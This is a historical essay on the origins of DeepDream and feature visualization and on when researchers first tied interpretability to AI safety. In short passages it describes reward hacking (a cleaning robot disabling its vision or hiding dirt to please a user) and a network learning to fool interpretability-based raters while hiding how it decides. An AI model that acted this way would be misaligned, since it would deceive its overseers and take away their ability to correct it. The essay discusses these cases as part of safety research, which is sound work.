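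Six months later, the same three researchers and two others published the webcam program, and they mentioned fooling images as an obstacle to good pictures. Their paper describes the images that plain gradient ascent finds as a collection of "hacks" and adds new penalties meant to suppress them.

### The ordinary motives of the field

Sorted by kind, the reasons look like this:

| Reason | Who gave it |
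|---|---|
| Understanding networks | Erhan and colleagues; Zeiler and Fergus; Simonyan and colleagues; Szegedy and colleagues; Mahendran and Vedaldi; Nguyen and colleagues (2014); Olah in *Visualizing Representations*; Yosinski and colleagues |
| Better models | Zeiler and Fergus; Szegedy and colleagues; Yosinski and colleagues; *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in CNNs* |
| Debugging | Zeiler and Fergus |
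| Comparison with the brain or human vision | Erhan and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues (2014) |
| Security | Nguyen and colleagues (2014) |

Zeiler and Fergus's work best fits Stokes's category of use-inspired basic research, because their practical aim led them to use the pictures to rebuild the network. For Erhan, Simonyan, Mahendran and their co-authors, better models were a more distant hope, so their work is closer to pure basic research or to what the OECD calls oriented basic research. In both cases, the intended use was a more accurate or better-designed network.

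Simonyan and colleagues thanked the European Research Council for funding. Zeiler and Fergus thanked the US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research and the Sloan fellowship programme, and Nguyen and colleagues thanked a NASA fellowship that Yosinski held. None of these sources was specific to AI safety, so the researchers had no grant-related reason to mention it.

The lack of any mention of safety in a technical paper is weak evidence that the researchers had no safety motive, but these papers also give other reasons, which account for the experiments. An unstated safety motive would have had to exist alongside those reasons and leave no trace in the work. That is possible for any of these researchers, including Clune and Yosinski, whose papers don't establish what they privately thought about AI risk.

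The fooling paper mentions driverless cars and security cameras, so at least one computer vision research group felt free to raise present-day harms. The absence of safety concerns from the other papers is therefore slightly stronger evidence that safety did not motivate them. A worry about future systems that people could not control would have been more awkward to include, so its absence remains weak evidence that researchers did not have it.

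## Why was DeepDream made?

Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google, developed DeepDream outside his official duties because he wanted to know how vision networks work. When he and two colleagues published the method in June 2015, they gave reasons much like those in the university papers and did not mention AI safety. Artists began using it within weeks, and the exhibition and auction that followed made it easy to think DeepDream had been an art project from the start.

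### The night of 18 May 2015

Arthur I. Miller, a historian of science, interviewed Mordvintsev for his book *The Artist in the Machine*. Miller writes that Mordvintsev arrived at Google's Zurich office worried because few teams there did computer vision. Google then assigned him to SafeSearch.

SafeSearch keeps pornography and spam out of search results. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with AI safety, because it protects people from web content rather than from AI systems. DeepDream was also not part of the SafeSearch work. Google allowed engineers to spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects, and *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*, a text by Kate Vass Galerie, which sells Mordvintsev's pictures, describes his study of neural networks as one of these.

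Mordvintsev was sceptical of deep networks until conversations with colleagues changed his mind. According to Miller, he became obsessed with why convolutional networks worked at all and what happened in the hidden layers between their input and output. He studied earlier papers and experimented with networks other people had trained. The gallery shows a few pictures from just before DeepDream, part of a set of 1,000 that he made with AlexNet using a method based on an earlier paper. The title refers to 1,000 classes. He was apparently already doing ordinary activation maximization.

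In Miller's account, Mordvintsev woke just after midnight on 18 May, thinking he had heard an intruder. He found the terrace door locked, stood in his living room and suddenly realized what to program. By two in the morning he had written a report full of pictures, and he posted several of the pictures on an internal Google site. His first test picture showed a cat and a beagle. He ran only the cat's part through the network several times and got an animal with two pairs of eyes on its head and another pair on its haunches.

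Mordvintsev told the story a little differently to an art blogger, Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*. He said a nightmare woke him, and at two in the morning he started work on an experiment he had had in mind "for quite a while". Bailey also reproduces an early DeepDream picture dated 16 May, two days before that night.

Miller adds that the pictures arrived in the late afternoon in California, when Google's headquarters was busy. But 18 May 2015 was a Monday, so two that morning in Zurich was five on Sunday afternoon in California. Miller's account would fit better if the gallery's phrase, "late on the night of May 18", means the night from Monday to Tuesday. This doesn't affect the question of motive, but it does suggest that the details come from memory and that the sudden idea was one step in a series of trials.

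Miller also overstates how much DeepDream differed from earlier research. He writes that a team at Oxford had adjusted the connections between neurons, and that Mordvintsev's great idea was to keep the connections fixed and let the image change. But Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose reconstructions match his description of the Oxford work, also kept the connections fixed and changed the image. Mordvintsev differed in enlarging a photograph's activations instead of matching them. DeepDream was therefore a fairly small change to a method that researchers were already using to study networks.

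### A failed attempt to sharpen a picture

Mordvintsev told Bailey that his immediate aim that night was image super-resolution, which means sharpening a picture by filling in plausible detail. He hoped a classifier could find faint traces of the patterns it had learned and strengthen them. The network did add details, he said, "but not the ones I expected".

The details in DeepDream's images came from the training data. About 120 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet contest were dog breeds. To tell a husky from a malamute, a network needs many units that respond to fur, snouts and eyes. A dark round spot in a photograph of something else may activate some of these units slightly, and DeepDream amplifies this response until a dog's face appears. The same program draws buildings and landscapes when it uses a network trained on MIT's Places collection.

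This recollection seems to conflict with Miller's account, in which Mordvintsev wanted to know how networks reason. Both are probably true. He had spent months trying to understand networks, and sharpening a photograph was one experiment within that project. The texts he and his colleagues published in 2015 support the aim of understanding networks and don't mention sharpening photographs. Still, people rarely invent a story in which their experiment didn't do what they wanted, so there is little reason to doubt the recollection.

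Mordvintsev also told Bailey, "It all started as research for me." By 2019 he called himself an artist, and Bailey thought his pictures belonged in a museum, so he had more to gain from claiming an artistic beginning than from denying one. The gallery would also gain from an artistic beginning, but it too says that he regarded the pictures at the time as by-products of his research. He describes his habit on his website: "I visualize things to understand how they work." None of these accounts mentions a wish to make AI safe.

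### The reasons in the June 2015 post

Mordvintsev published the method on Google's research blog with Christopher Olah, then a software engineering intern, and Mike Tyka, another software engineer. Google dates the post 18 June, but KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, dated it 17 June.

Mordvintsev and colleagues began by writing that neural networks were very useful, but that people understood "surprisingly little of why certain models work and others don't". They described what the layers of a network do and showed how to make a picture of a class such as "banana". They were surprised that networks trained only to tell pictures apart also contain much of the information needed to make them.

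They then said this was important as a way to check what a network had learned. People train a network by showing it examples and hope that it picks out what matters. For example, it should learn that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines but can have any size or colour. "But how do you check that the network has correctly learned the right features?" they asked, and suggested looking at the network's picture of a fork. They gave the dumbbells with arms attached as an example of a network that had learned something else.

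The dumbbell passage comes closest to safety, but it describes ordinary activation maximization, not DeepDream, the method that made the post famous. The post introduces DeepDream only afterward, and Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed less for it. They said it gives "a qualitative sense of the level of abstraction" that a layer has reached.

Near its end, "Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks" listed three uses for its techniques: understanding and visualizing how networks classify, improving their architecture, and checking what they had learned. It stated these uses as fact, then raised the possibility that neural networks "could become a tool for artists" or even shed a little light on the roots of creativity. It did not mention AI safety, accidents or harm.

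That omission is weak evidence about motive, as it would be in a conference paper, because someone with a safety motive might well have avoided discussing the dangers of a company's technology on its own research blog. But Mordvintsev and colleagues had just asked how anyone could know that a network had learned the right thing, which was a natural place for a serious example, and they used forks and dumbbells. At about the same time, Nguyen and colleagues were writing about driverless cars in their discussion of fooling images. The post also had three authors, who may have had different motives, so it is better evidence of what they were willing to publish together than of what any one of them intended.

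### What the dumbbells prove

The dumbbell passage in effect describes an audit. Someone expects the network to have learned a certain thing, inspects the trained model, finds a difference and guesses the cause. Mordvintsev and colleagues stated the purpose when they wrote that visualization "can help us correct these kinds of training mishaps." An engineer inspecting a medical classifier would follow the same steps.

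It is an audit that stops early, though. The picture shows that an arm raises the score for "dumbbell". It does not show whether the network makes mistakes because of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is

S = 2d + a

where d is 1 if the picture contains a dumbbell and 0 if not, and a does the same for an arm. A dumbbell on the floor scores 2, an arm alone scores 1, and the two together score 3. Maximizing S will produce a dumbbell with an arm.

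If the best competing class scores 1.5 on all of these pictures, the network recognizes the dumbbell on the floor and does not mistake a bare arm for one, so the arm is extra evidence that does no harm. If the competing class scores 2.5, the network misses every dumbbell that nobody is holding. The synthesized picture is the same in both cases because the program uses only S.

An auditor could find out which case applies by collecting photographs of dumbbells without arms and counting the network's errors. To fix the problem, the auditor would add such photographs to the training set, retrain the network and check whether the errors fell. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported neither test and only guessed at the cause. Zeiler and Fergus had gone further two years earlier by using their pictures to redesign a network and measuring the improvement.

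A training fault is also not dangerous in itself. Nobody is harmed if a photo search misses a dumbbell. Mordvintsev and colleagues could easily have argued that the same fault would matter in a hospital or a car, but they didn't. On this evidence, the post doesn't count as safety research by its framing. It partly qualifies in the design sense, because a class picture is suited to finding faults, but they didn't test how well it finds them.

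The public soon did a rough audit of its own. In July 2015, Rhizome, an organisation for digital art, published an article whose writer wondered why DeepDream put eyes and dogs' faces everywhere. Using a clue from a Reddit discussion, the writer traced the dogs to a task in the 2012 ImageNet contest with 120 dog categories. The pictures had led someone with no access to Google's work to a real fact about the training data, as an auditor would want. Curiosity about the strange pictures prompted the search, and no one was looking for a hazard.

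### From code release to auction

Within days of the post, the Christian Science Monitor's *Google builds neural network, makes it hallucinate* called the pictures "art both beautiful and strange". By the gallery's count, more than 100 articles appeared in the same period. When KQED reported on the post in July, it had 2,324 comments. One reader asked, "Should I be scared?", and another saw something deeply interesting "beyond the eye candy".

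On 1 July, Mordvintsev and colleagues released their code, after programmers and artists had both been asking how the pictures were made. They again described the program as a tool for understanding what each layer had learned, and added that it "also generated some beautiful art". They also helped to attach the artistic label themselves, by calling the June post one "about Neural Network art" in the code's short description, although most of that post is about understanding and checking networks.

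Running the code took some skill, but websites soon appeared that ran it for anyone who uploaded a picture. One let visitors choose between "a nap" and "a night's sleep", which set how long the program kept amplifying. More experienced users changed the method. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he had trained a network on album covers, with a category for skulls, and that it tended to turn faces into skulls. He also switched off some of a network's activations, which he called "neural lobotomy", and liked the resulting textures. To learn what parts of a network do, researchers switch them off in much the same way.

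Some artists had independently made a similar picture. According to Rhizome's article, Adam Harvey, Mike Krieger and Trevor Paglen had worked backwards from a vision system to its ideal goldfish, an orange blur on an empty background, for a conference in the same year. They wanted to understand how such systems might be changing visual culture and society. Mordvintsev and colleagues had made a similar picture of a banana for a different reason, so the technique alone doesn't show why people used it.

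Tyka did more than anyone else to turn DeepDream into gallery art. He had a doctorate in biophysics and had been making art since 2009, later including sculptures of protein molecules. At Google he worked on mapping the neurons of fly and mouse brains, according to *Synthetic Neuron Creation* (Jankevics, 2021). *Mike Tyka*, a profile by the San Francisco arts foundation Gray Area, says his work on neural networks "naturally spilled over" into his art. He told Jankevics that fear of AI taking over the world distracts people from present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Although he said this six years after DeepDream, it gives no support to the idea that worry about future systems had drawn him to the project.

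*Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (Tyka, 2016), posted on 22 February, announced two days of events at Gray Area. An exhibition and auction of 29 works opened on Friday 26 February, and a symposium on machine learning and art followed on Saturday. According to Gray Area's *DeepDream Art and Machine Learning Symposium 2016 recap*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led Google's machine intelligence group in Seattle, called the show the "inaugural event" of a new Google programme, Artists and Machine Intelligence. Tyka co-founded the programme.

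In *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence*, an essay that introduces the programme, Agüera y Arcas asked what new kinds of art become possible with technology that resembles the brain as well as the eye. He also mentioned danger, noting that many people who worked on machine intelligence had signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. He did not suggest that DeepDream could help prevent such dangers.

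About 800 people came on the Friday evening, Cade Metz reported in *Google’s Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art*. The auction included four of Tyka's pictures. The organisers grouped the works by four techniques, including class visualization, which had produced the dumbbells.

The highest price at the auction was $8,000, according to Brueck (2016), in *Google’s Computers Are Making Thousands as Artists*, and Artnet News' *Google’s ‘Inceptionism’ Art Sells Big at San Francisco Auction*, which both cite the Wall Street Journal. Memo Akten, who made the work, confirms the price separately in *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (memo.tv, 2015). Reports of the total differ. Metz gives roughly $84,000, in a story he updated with figures from Google, while Akten gives $97,600 and Kelsey Campbell-Dollaghan, in *Inside Gray Area & Google’s First DeepDream Art Show*,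 gives almost $98,000. The higher total, about $3,400 for each of the 29 works, is more likely because two accounts agree on it and Akten's figure is precise, though both could come from Gray Area, which received all the proceeds.

Akten used DeepDream to make a picture about harm from AI. He started from a satellite view and made a portrait of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as an all-seeing eye. In the accompanying text, he blamed internet companies and governments for funding deep learning in order to watch people. He was concerned with what powerful institutions deliberately do with AI, and did not present DeepDream as a way of making networks safer.

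### Did the art come first?

The order of events suggests that DeepDream did not originate as art. Mordvintsev was studying vision networks by early 2015, before he had any striking pictures. Tyka, who had the best claim to an artistic motive, wrote in February 2016 that the technique had helped people understand networks and that artists began experimenting after the blog post, and especially after the code release. Metz likewise reported that the technique began as a way to understand networks and that Tyka then "seized on" it for art. Joshua To, who curated the exhibition, told Campbell-Dollaghan that the online craze inspired the show. Preparations took six months, so they began around the end of August 2015, about two months after the release.

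Mordvintsev's own art also came later. Verse, a site that sells digital art, dates his series "Looking at the Clouds" to July 2015, soon after the release, and "Inner Worlds" to November. Verse says he took up art more seriously in 2017, encouraged by his wife.

Scholars of art and creativity also describe DeepDream as a product of research. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) says the pictures came from research into what network units respond to and "turned out to be striking". *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a paper on machine-made images and art history, considers the method far more valuable for knowledge than for its immediate application to art. DeepDream's use in galleries fits "Fermi's quadrant", the category for new uses of existing knowledge.

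But Mordvintsev and Tyka were also interested in art. As a boy, Mordvintsev typed in small programs that drew geometric patterns on an old television, and in 2009 he showed a piece of computer art called "The Flow" at a festival in Helsinki. Tyka was a practising sculptor. Their June post included a Seurat painting that a colleague had run through the program, and a section on repeatedly zooming into the output to produce an endless stream of new pictures. Mordvintsev and colleagues described the zooming as a way to explore what the network had learned, but it also produced striking videos. Both men plainly enjoyed how the results looked, and this may have affected which experiments they pursued and which pictures they published.

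Mordvintsev's program did not work as he intended on that night in May, and this certainly affected which experiment other people remember. If it had worked, it would only have made a photograph of a cat slightly sharper.

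## Who connected feature visualization with AI safety by 2016?

Olah and five co-authors connected the two in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, a year after the DeepDream post. Olah and Dario Amodei were joint first authors. The paper mentions research on visualizing neural networks in one line near the end, under "Related Problems in Safety". None of its five main problems concerns looking inside a network.

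Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They wanted to describe accidents in terms of ordinary machine learning, so that researchers could start experiments immediately.

### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues illustrate each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

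| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

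In the first two cases, the designer gave the robot the wrong objective. In the third, the objective is right, but checking it often would take too many resources. The last two arise from learning, either because trying things out is risky or because the training data was inadequate.

Feature visualization could have had a place in at least two of these. Distributional shift means that a system meets different inputs in use from those in its training data, and the dumbbells with arms attached are a small example of how that can go wrong. But the methods that Amodei and colleagues review for this problem are statistical. One of them, importance weighting, estimates how a model will do on new data by counting each labelled example

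p*(x) / p₀(x)

times, where p₀(x) is how common such an input is in training and p*(x) how common it is in use.

In a made-up example, 1% of the dumbbells in the training data lie on the floor and 99% are in someone's hand, but in use the split is even. The network misses 40% of the dumbbells on the floor and 2% of those in a hand. Its error rate on the training mix is 2.4%, which looks low. Importance weighting counts each floor photograph 50 times and each of the others about half a time, which gives the error rate to expect in use, 21%.

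If the training data contains no dumbbells on the floor, as Mordvintsev and colleagues suspected of theirs, there is no such example to count 50 times. A synthesized picture of the class could still show the arm, so visualization would have covered a case that this method can't. Olah and Amodei were among the people best placed to notice this, and they cite the DeepDream post elsewhere in the paper, but they didn't make the argument.

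Reward hacking is even closer to activation maximization. A robot may judge its success with a neural network that has learned what a clean office looks like. Amodei and colleagues warn that such a learned reward may have "pathologically high values" for some strange inputs, which the robot could then seek out. Activation maximization searches for inputs of this kind, and it can find images like the evolved ones that AlexNet classified as starfish with high confidence. As one defence, Amodei and colleagues propose a second system that looks for situations the first one rates highly and a person rates low. They compare it with generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, and cite Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples for the underlying weakness, but again they don't mention visualization.

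### One line on transparency

The eighth section of the paper surveys related efforts. Its last part names six topics on which other researchers were already working: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. For transparency, Amodei and colleagues give a single question, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?", and four references:

- Olah's *Visualizing Representations*, the blog essay of January 2015
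- the paper by Yosinski and colleagues on their webcam program
- the DeepDream post by Mordvintsev and colleagues
- a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on synthesizing a neuron's preferred inputs with a generator network

All four references are about visualization, and Olah wrote or co-wrote two of them. That suggests he chose them, although any of the six authors could have. The bibliography has 170 entries but omits Erhan and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus, Simonyan and colleagues, and Mahendran and Vedaldi. The line seems more like a short list of recent references from someone who knew the subject than a claim that all the visualization research since 2009 was part of AI safety.

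The list also includes the paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on images that fool classifiers, but under security, which covers what an adversary can do to a system. The three had raised that concern in print themselves. Yosinski and Clune also have work listed under transparency, a connection that Amodei and colleagues made for them.

A place on this list is fairly weak evidence of why anyone did the work. The word "safety" appears in the heading, but the text below it is about the "social impacts" of AI, and the references under policy include a study of how many jobs automation threatens in OECD countries. Nobody would conclude that the economists behind that study were doing AI safety research. Amodei and colleagues did write that all six topics had "both urgency and great promise" and expected them to overlap fruitfully with their own. But their introduction names the neighbouring fields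 they strongly support, and transparency is not among them.

The question they attach to transparency is also close to the one that opened the DeepDream post. The stated motive was understanding in both cases, but in 2016 it appeared under the heading of AI safety.

The word "transparency" appears twice more in the paper, both times with another meaning that doesn't require looking inside the network. In the discussion of side effects, "goal transparency" means that an observer can easily tell from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to do, and the agent would be rewarded for this. Under scalable oversight, the idea is that an agent that rarely sees its true reward has to rely on signals that are easier to get, such as whether the user looks pleased, and so has a reason to keep those signals accurate. For example, it would learn not to hide dirt under a rug, because that would please the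 user without earning the true reward.

### What this says about Olah in 2015

By June 2016, Olah was clearly interested in AI safety, including the safety of future systems. In the post that announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", he called the paper's five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". He explained each problem briefly and did not mention transparency or his own work on visualization. If he already thought of feature visualization as a contribution to safety, the post was an obvious place to say so. But it summarized a paper by six people, and a digression on his own research might have looked odd.

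Olah's announcement appeared on Google's research blog, where the DeepDream post had appeared a year and four days earlier. Google was evidently willing to publish about AI safety there in 2016, which makes it somewhat less likely that the DeepDream post left out safety only because it was on a company blog. But Google may have been less willing in 2015, before anyone had presented AI safety in a way that sounded like engineering.

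Amodei and colleagues also note that two of them had published informal pieces on safety, which inspired parts of the paper. The references identify the two as Steinhardt and Christiano. Steinhardt's piece is dated 24 June 2015, six days after the DeepDream post. The same section cites Olah's January 2015 essay, but under transparency. If Olah had already published something he regarded as an essay on AI safety, his co-authors would probably have cited it here, since he could have reminded them of it. The lack of such a citation is better evidence than a technical paper that doesn't mention safety, because the authors were listing earlier writing on the subject, but it concerns only what he had published.

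Amodei explained how the paper came about in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview published on 31 August for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large risks from technology. His interest had grown out of his work on speech recognition systems, which did very well with clear recordings of unaccented American speakers but failed badly on accents and noise. Then Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, which he blamed partly on training data made up largely of photos of white people. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about machines more intelligent than people. He found them thought-provoking but preferred problems he could test on existing systems.

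In the interview, Amodei introduced Olah as his main co-author, who had "done a lot of work on visualization" and written blog posts that taught machine learning to a wide audience. He didn't present the visualization work as a reason for Olah's involvement or part of the safety agenda, and he didn't say when Olah became interested in safety. For the gorilla case, he proposed a classifier that detects when a picture is unlike anything in its training data and becomes more cautious. He didn't bring up visualization there, though another option would have been to look at what the classifier had learned to associate with each label.

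Only Conn, who introduced the conversation, brought up transparency. The White House speakers who wanted to discuss only short-term issues had gone on to talk about control, transparency and bias, which she thought mattered in the long term too. So the argument that transparency would help with both short-term and long-term safety was being made by August 2016, but here Conn made it, not Amodei, and she didn't connect it to feature visualization.

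I think the 2016 paper is some evidence that Olah already cared about safety in 2015, because people who help write a long research agenda have usually cared about its subject for more than a few weeks. But the paper came out a full year after the DeepDream post, and the field was growing during that year. Amodei told Seth Baum, an AI risk researcher who interviewed him, that too few people had been working on safety a year earlier and that more were now joining. Amodei himself had built speech recognizers before he began to worry about how they fail. Olah may have come to safety in a similar way, but the paper, the post and the interview don't establish whether he did so before or after DeepDream.

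### The open letter of January 2015

A signature on an open letter might have been an earlier trace of this connection. Galef (2015) reported in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January 2015 that leading researchers had called for work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The letter accompanied the agenda of Russell and colleagues and came out in the same month as Olah's essay.

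The magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence printed the earliest names under the letter, which Russell and colleagues had signed first. Steinhardt and Christiano are among them, as one would expect from their later writing. So are three people with some connection to visualization:

- Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2009 paper that introduced activation maximization
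- Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the paper on adversarial examples
- Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who a year later was promoting DeepDream as art

Olah, Mordvintsev, Tyka, Yosinski and Clune are not among these signatories. We can infer almost nothing from this, because the magazine printed only a little over a hundred names, about 1% of the 11,251 signatures the letter has on its website. The printed names lean heavily towards professors, company founders and people already working on AI risk, and Olah was none of these in January 2015.

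A signature would have been modest evidence in any case, because the letter asked for research to ensure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly anyone would oppose. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed it, though Amodei described him in 2016 as a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI. Bengio's signature likewise doesn't show that he saw activation maximization as a safety method, either in 2015 or when he worked on it in 2009.

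Agüera y Arcas signed the letter, and Amodei and colleagues thank him in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for helpful discussions. He therefore knew both the paper and the DeepDream pictures well. Yet the only danger he discusses in his own essay on the pictures is autonomous weapons. Evidently, someone could have both interests without connecting them. Mordvintsev, Tyka, Yosinski and Clune neither wrote the paper nor are thanked in it, so its acknowledgments are no evidence of how they saw their own work.

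### Visualization in the other safety agendas

The agenda published with the open letter first appeared before DeepDream, but it could have cited the papers by Zeiler and Fergus and by Simonyan and colleagues, which were more than a year old. Russell and colleagues cite three works on verifying neural networks. On how learned versions of human concepts carry over to new situations, the agenda's closest topic to feature visualization, they cite only a paper on "friendly" AI by Tegmark, a co-author of the agenda.

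They had nevertheless come across the idea that understanding a system might make it safer, since they quote a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that saw value in methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". The panel meant what a system might do, whereas feature visualization shows what a channel detects, so connecting the two would have taken a further step.

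The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a more basic reason for the distance. MIRI (2016) described its general research agenda as agnostic about whether advanced AI would resemble present-day machine learning. Researchers who held that view had no special reason to study the channels of one image classifier. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second programme that did assume a resemblance, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight research areas for it.

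One of these, informed oversight, sounds like interpretability, but Jessica Taylor wanted the system itself to provide the explanation. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, describes informed oversight as designing "more transparent ML systems" whose operators can understand the reasons for an action. In a talk on the agenda that year, which became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor gave the example of a system that writes stories and gets a reward from a human reader. The system might copy a story, and the reader might never find the original. Taylor proposed training the system to submit a report with the story to help the reader judge it. With feature visualization, a researcher works out the explanation from the weights, whether or not the system was built to help.

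Taylor also discussed a problem very like the dumbbells. Training a classifier only on house cats and dogs doesn't settle whether it should count a lion as a cat. She started from a method called "knows what it knows" learning, in which a program keeps every model that fits the examples so far and compares their predictions on each new input. If the predictions differ by more than a set amount, the program requests an answer from a person. With dumbbells, one model that fits the training photographs might require an arm and another might not, so they would disagree about a dumbbell on the floor and the program would request an answer. Taylor pointed out that this works only for very simple classes of model, and only if the true model is among them, so it was far from usable on a network like AlexNet. She didn't discuss inspecting the network's picture of the class, which was already possible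 in 2016.

She did use an adversarial example, a photograph that a classifier labeled a panda with 57% confidence and, after a tiny change, a gibbon with 99%. Adversarial examples were therefore part of the main argument in both this talk and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, while visualization had only the one line in the latter. People listing possible failures could use adversarial examples directly, because each one is a failure. A picture of a neuron is at best a tool for finding failures, and nobody had yet measured how well it worked.

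The Future of Life Institute later drew up a chart of safety research that borrowed heavily from both agendas, so the chart dates from the summer of 2016 at the earliest. Under "Monitoring", it lists "Interpretability of Blackboxes" and "Visualization and Situational Awareness". The first entry makes interpretability a separate topic, which it was not in the 2015 agenda or among the five problems of 2016. The second may refer to displays that keep an operator informed about a running system, not to feature visualization.

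## When did the visualization papers themselves begin to name safety?

The group behind DeepDream first named safety as a purpose of visualization in March 2018, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a Distill article by Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Mordvintsev and four others. By then Olah had been publicly interested in AI safety for more than a year and a half. The group's next two Distill articles, in 2019 and 2020, did not mention safety, so its stated reasons did not shift permanently from curiosity to safety.

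### The 2017 article

Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert began *Feature Visualization* by noting "a growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans". They added that the field of interpretability had formed in response to "these concerns", but did not say who was concerned or what might go wrong. Readers could take the concerns to be about safety, such as preventing accidents, or about medicine, such as giving doctors reasons for a diagnosis.

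Most of "Feature Visualization" is about how to make good pictures. In the conclusion, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert hoped that the technique, combined with other tools, would "empower humans to understand these systems". They didn't write about preventing harm, although Olah had been joint first author of a paper on AI safety 17 months earlier.

Amodei, the other first author of that paper, is one of 17 people they thanked for comments, thoughts and support. The list also includes Tyka and Agüera y Arcas, who had promoted DeepDream as art, and Andrea Vedaldi, who had co-written two of the early university papers, so it doesn't show what the work was for.

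Google's announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization*, came out the same day and does not mention safety either. Its opening question is whether readers have ever wondered what goes on inside neural networks, and it presents the new pictures as a continuation of DeepDream. The group hoped that other researchers would apply the techniques and that people would get a sense of their potential.

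### The 2018 article

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives three reasons in its first sentence for explaining a network's decisions: building confidence about how it will behave in the real world, detecting bias, and "scientific curiosity". The first two could count as safety reasons if AI safety includes present-day harms.

The article combines feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to a decision. It uses a simple version of attribution, in which a channel's contribution to a class score is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with that activation. Suppose a channel that detects floppy ears has an activation of 4, and the "Labrador retriever" score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. Its contribution is 2. A snout channel with an activation of 6 but a rate of only 0.1 contributes 0.6,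 which is less than the ear channel even though the snout channel is more active.

A list of such numbers means little on its own, because nobody knows what channel 538 detects. Olah and Satyanarayan therefore put a synthesized picture next to each number. They also grouped channels and positions that tend to be active together, since a person can't inspect tens of thousands of neurons one at a time. The resulting interactive diagrams show which detectors favoured one class over another.

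So far this is a tool for understanding networks that can also help check them. The argument most relevant to safety comes later, in a paragraph on training. When a goal is too subtle to write as a formula, one way to train a network for it is to have people rate the network's behaviour. Olah and Satyanarayan pointed out that a fault may never appear in the behaviour being rated. They proposed that people also use interfaces like theirs to rate how the network reached its decision.

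A bank might train two versions of a network to approve loans, one relying on income and the other on postcode. Both make the same decisions on every case the raters see, but they will differ when the bank opens in a city where postcode is a poor guide to income. Raters who see only the decisions will score both versions equally. If an interface shows them which features drove each decision, they can mark down the version that uses postcode, and further training will push the network away from relying on it.

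Olah and Satyanarayan warned that their own proposal could end with "the model fooling us", because this kind of training rewards a network for looking right in the interface. The bank's network might keep using postcodes through some combination of neurons that the interface doesn't display, and the raters would then trust it for the wrong reason.

This goes well beyond the one line on visualization in the 2016 safety paper. It is also close to the narrow meaning of AI safety, because one fear about more capable AI is that it could pass inspection while hiding how it decides. Olah and Satyanarayan did not mention such systems, but they ended by hoping that interpretability would help in "building fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". "Aligned" already described advanced AI that does what people intend, and MIRI had used it that way in the title of its 2016 agenda.

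The body of the article mentions safety in only two sentences, that last one and another that gives safety and fairness as examples of high stakes, where people need to be able to trust an interface. The article therefore counts as safety research by its framing but hardly by its design, since Olah and Satyanarayan did not train a network with feedback on its reasoning or measure whether people who used the diagrams found more faults than people who didn't.

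### The acknowledgments and the 2015 prototypes

In the acknowledgments, the group thanked Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey, Ajeya Cotra, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano for conversations "on the relationship of interpretability to safety." Amodei and Christiano had co-written the 2016 safety paper with Olah, and Dewey had co-written the 2015 research agenda.

Brown, Amodei and Christiano also co-authored a 2017 paper on training systems from human preferences, which Olah and Satyanarayan cited when they introduced their proposal. The article's safety argument therefore builds on a method that three of these six people had helped develop. The conversations probably shaped the argument, although it is unclear from the acknowledgments when they took place or who suggested what.

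According to the note on contributions, the work started earlier, with "exciting interface demonstrations by Alex in 2015", and many of the article's ideas also trace back to him. Alex Mordvintsev combined feature visualizations with activations and a technique for laying out high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Olah generalized this research in early 2017 and added attribution.

Whether safety was a motive or a later justification therefore depends on the part of the article. Mordvintsev made his prototypes in the year of DeepDream, when he and his colleagues gave understanding as their reason. No one recorded a safety purpose for the prototypes until 2018, when other people did, so for them safety is a retrospective justification. Olah's contribution came after the 2016 safety paper, and the article that first reported it also gave safety as a reason, so safety is a stated motive for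 his part.

On the day the article came out, Olah and Satyanarayan also signed Google's announcement, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They wrote that DeepDream had grown into a small art movement while they continued "the original line of research" behind it, on the question "how do neural networks do what they do?" They compared the new diagrams to an MRI scan and invited people to try the code, which could also make more artistic DeepDream images. They didn't mention safety, bias or human oversight.

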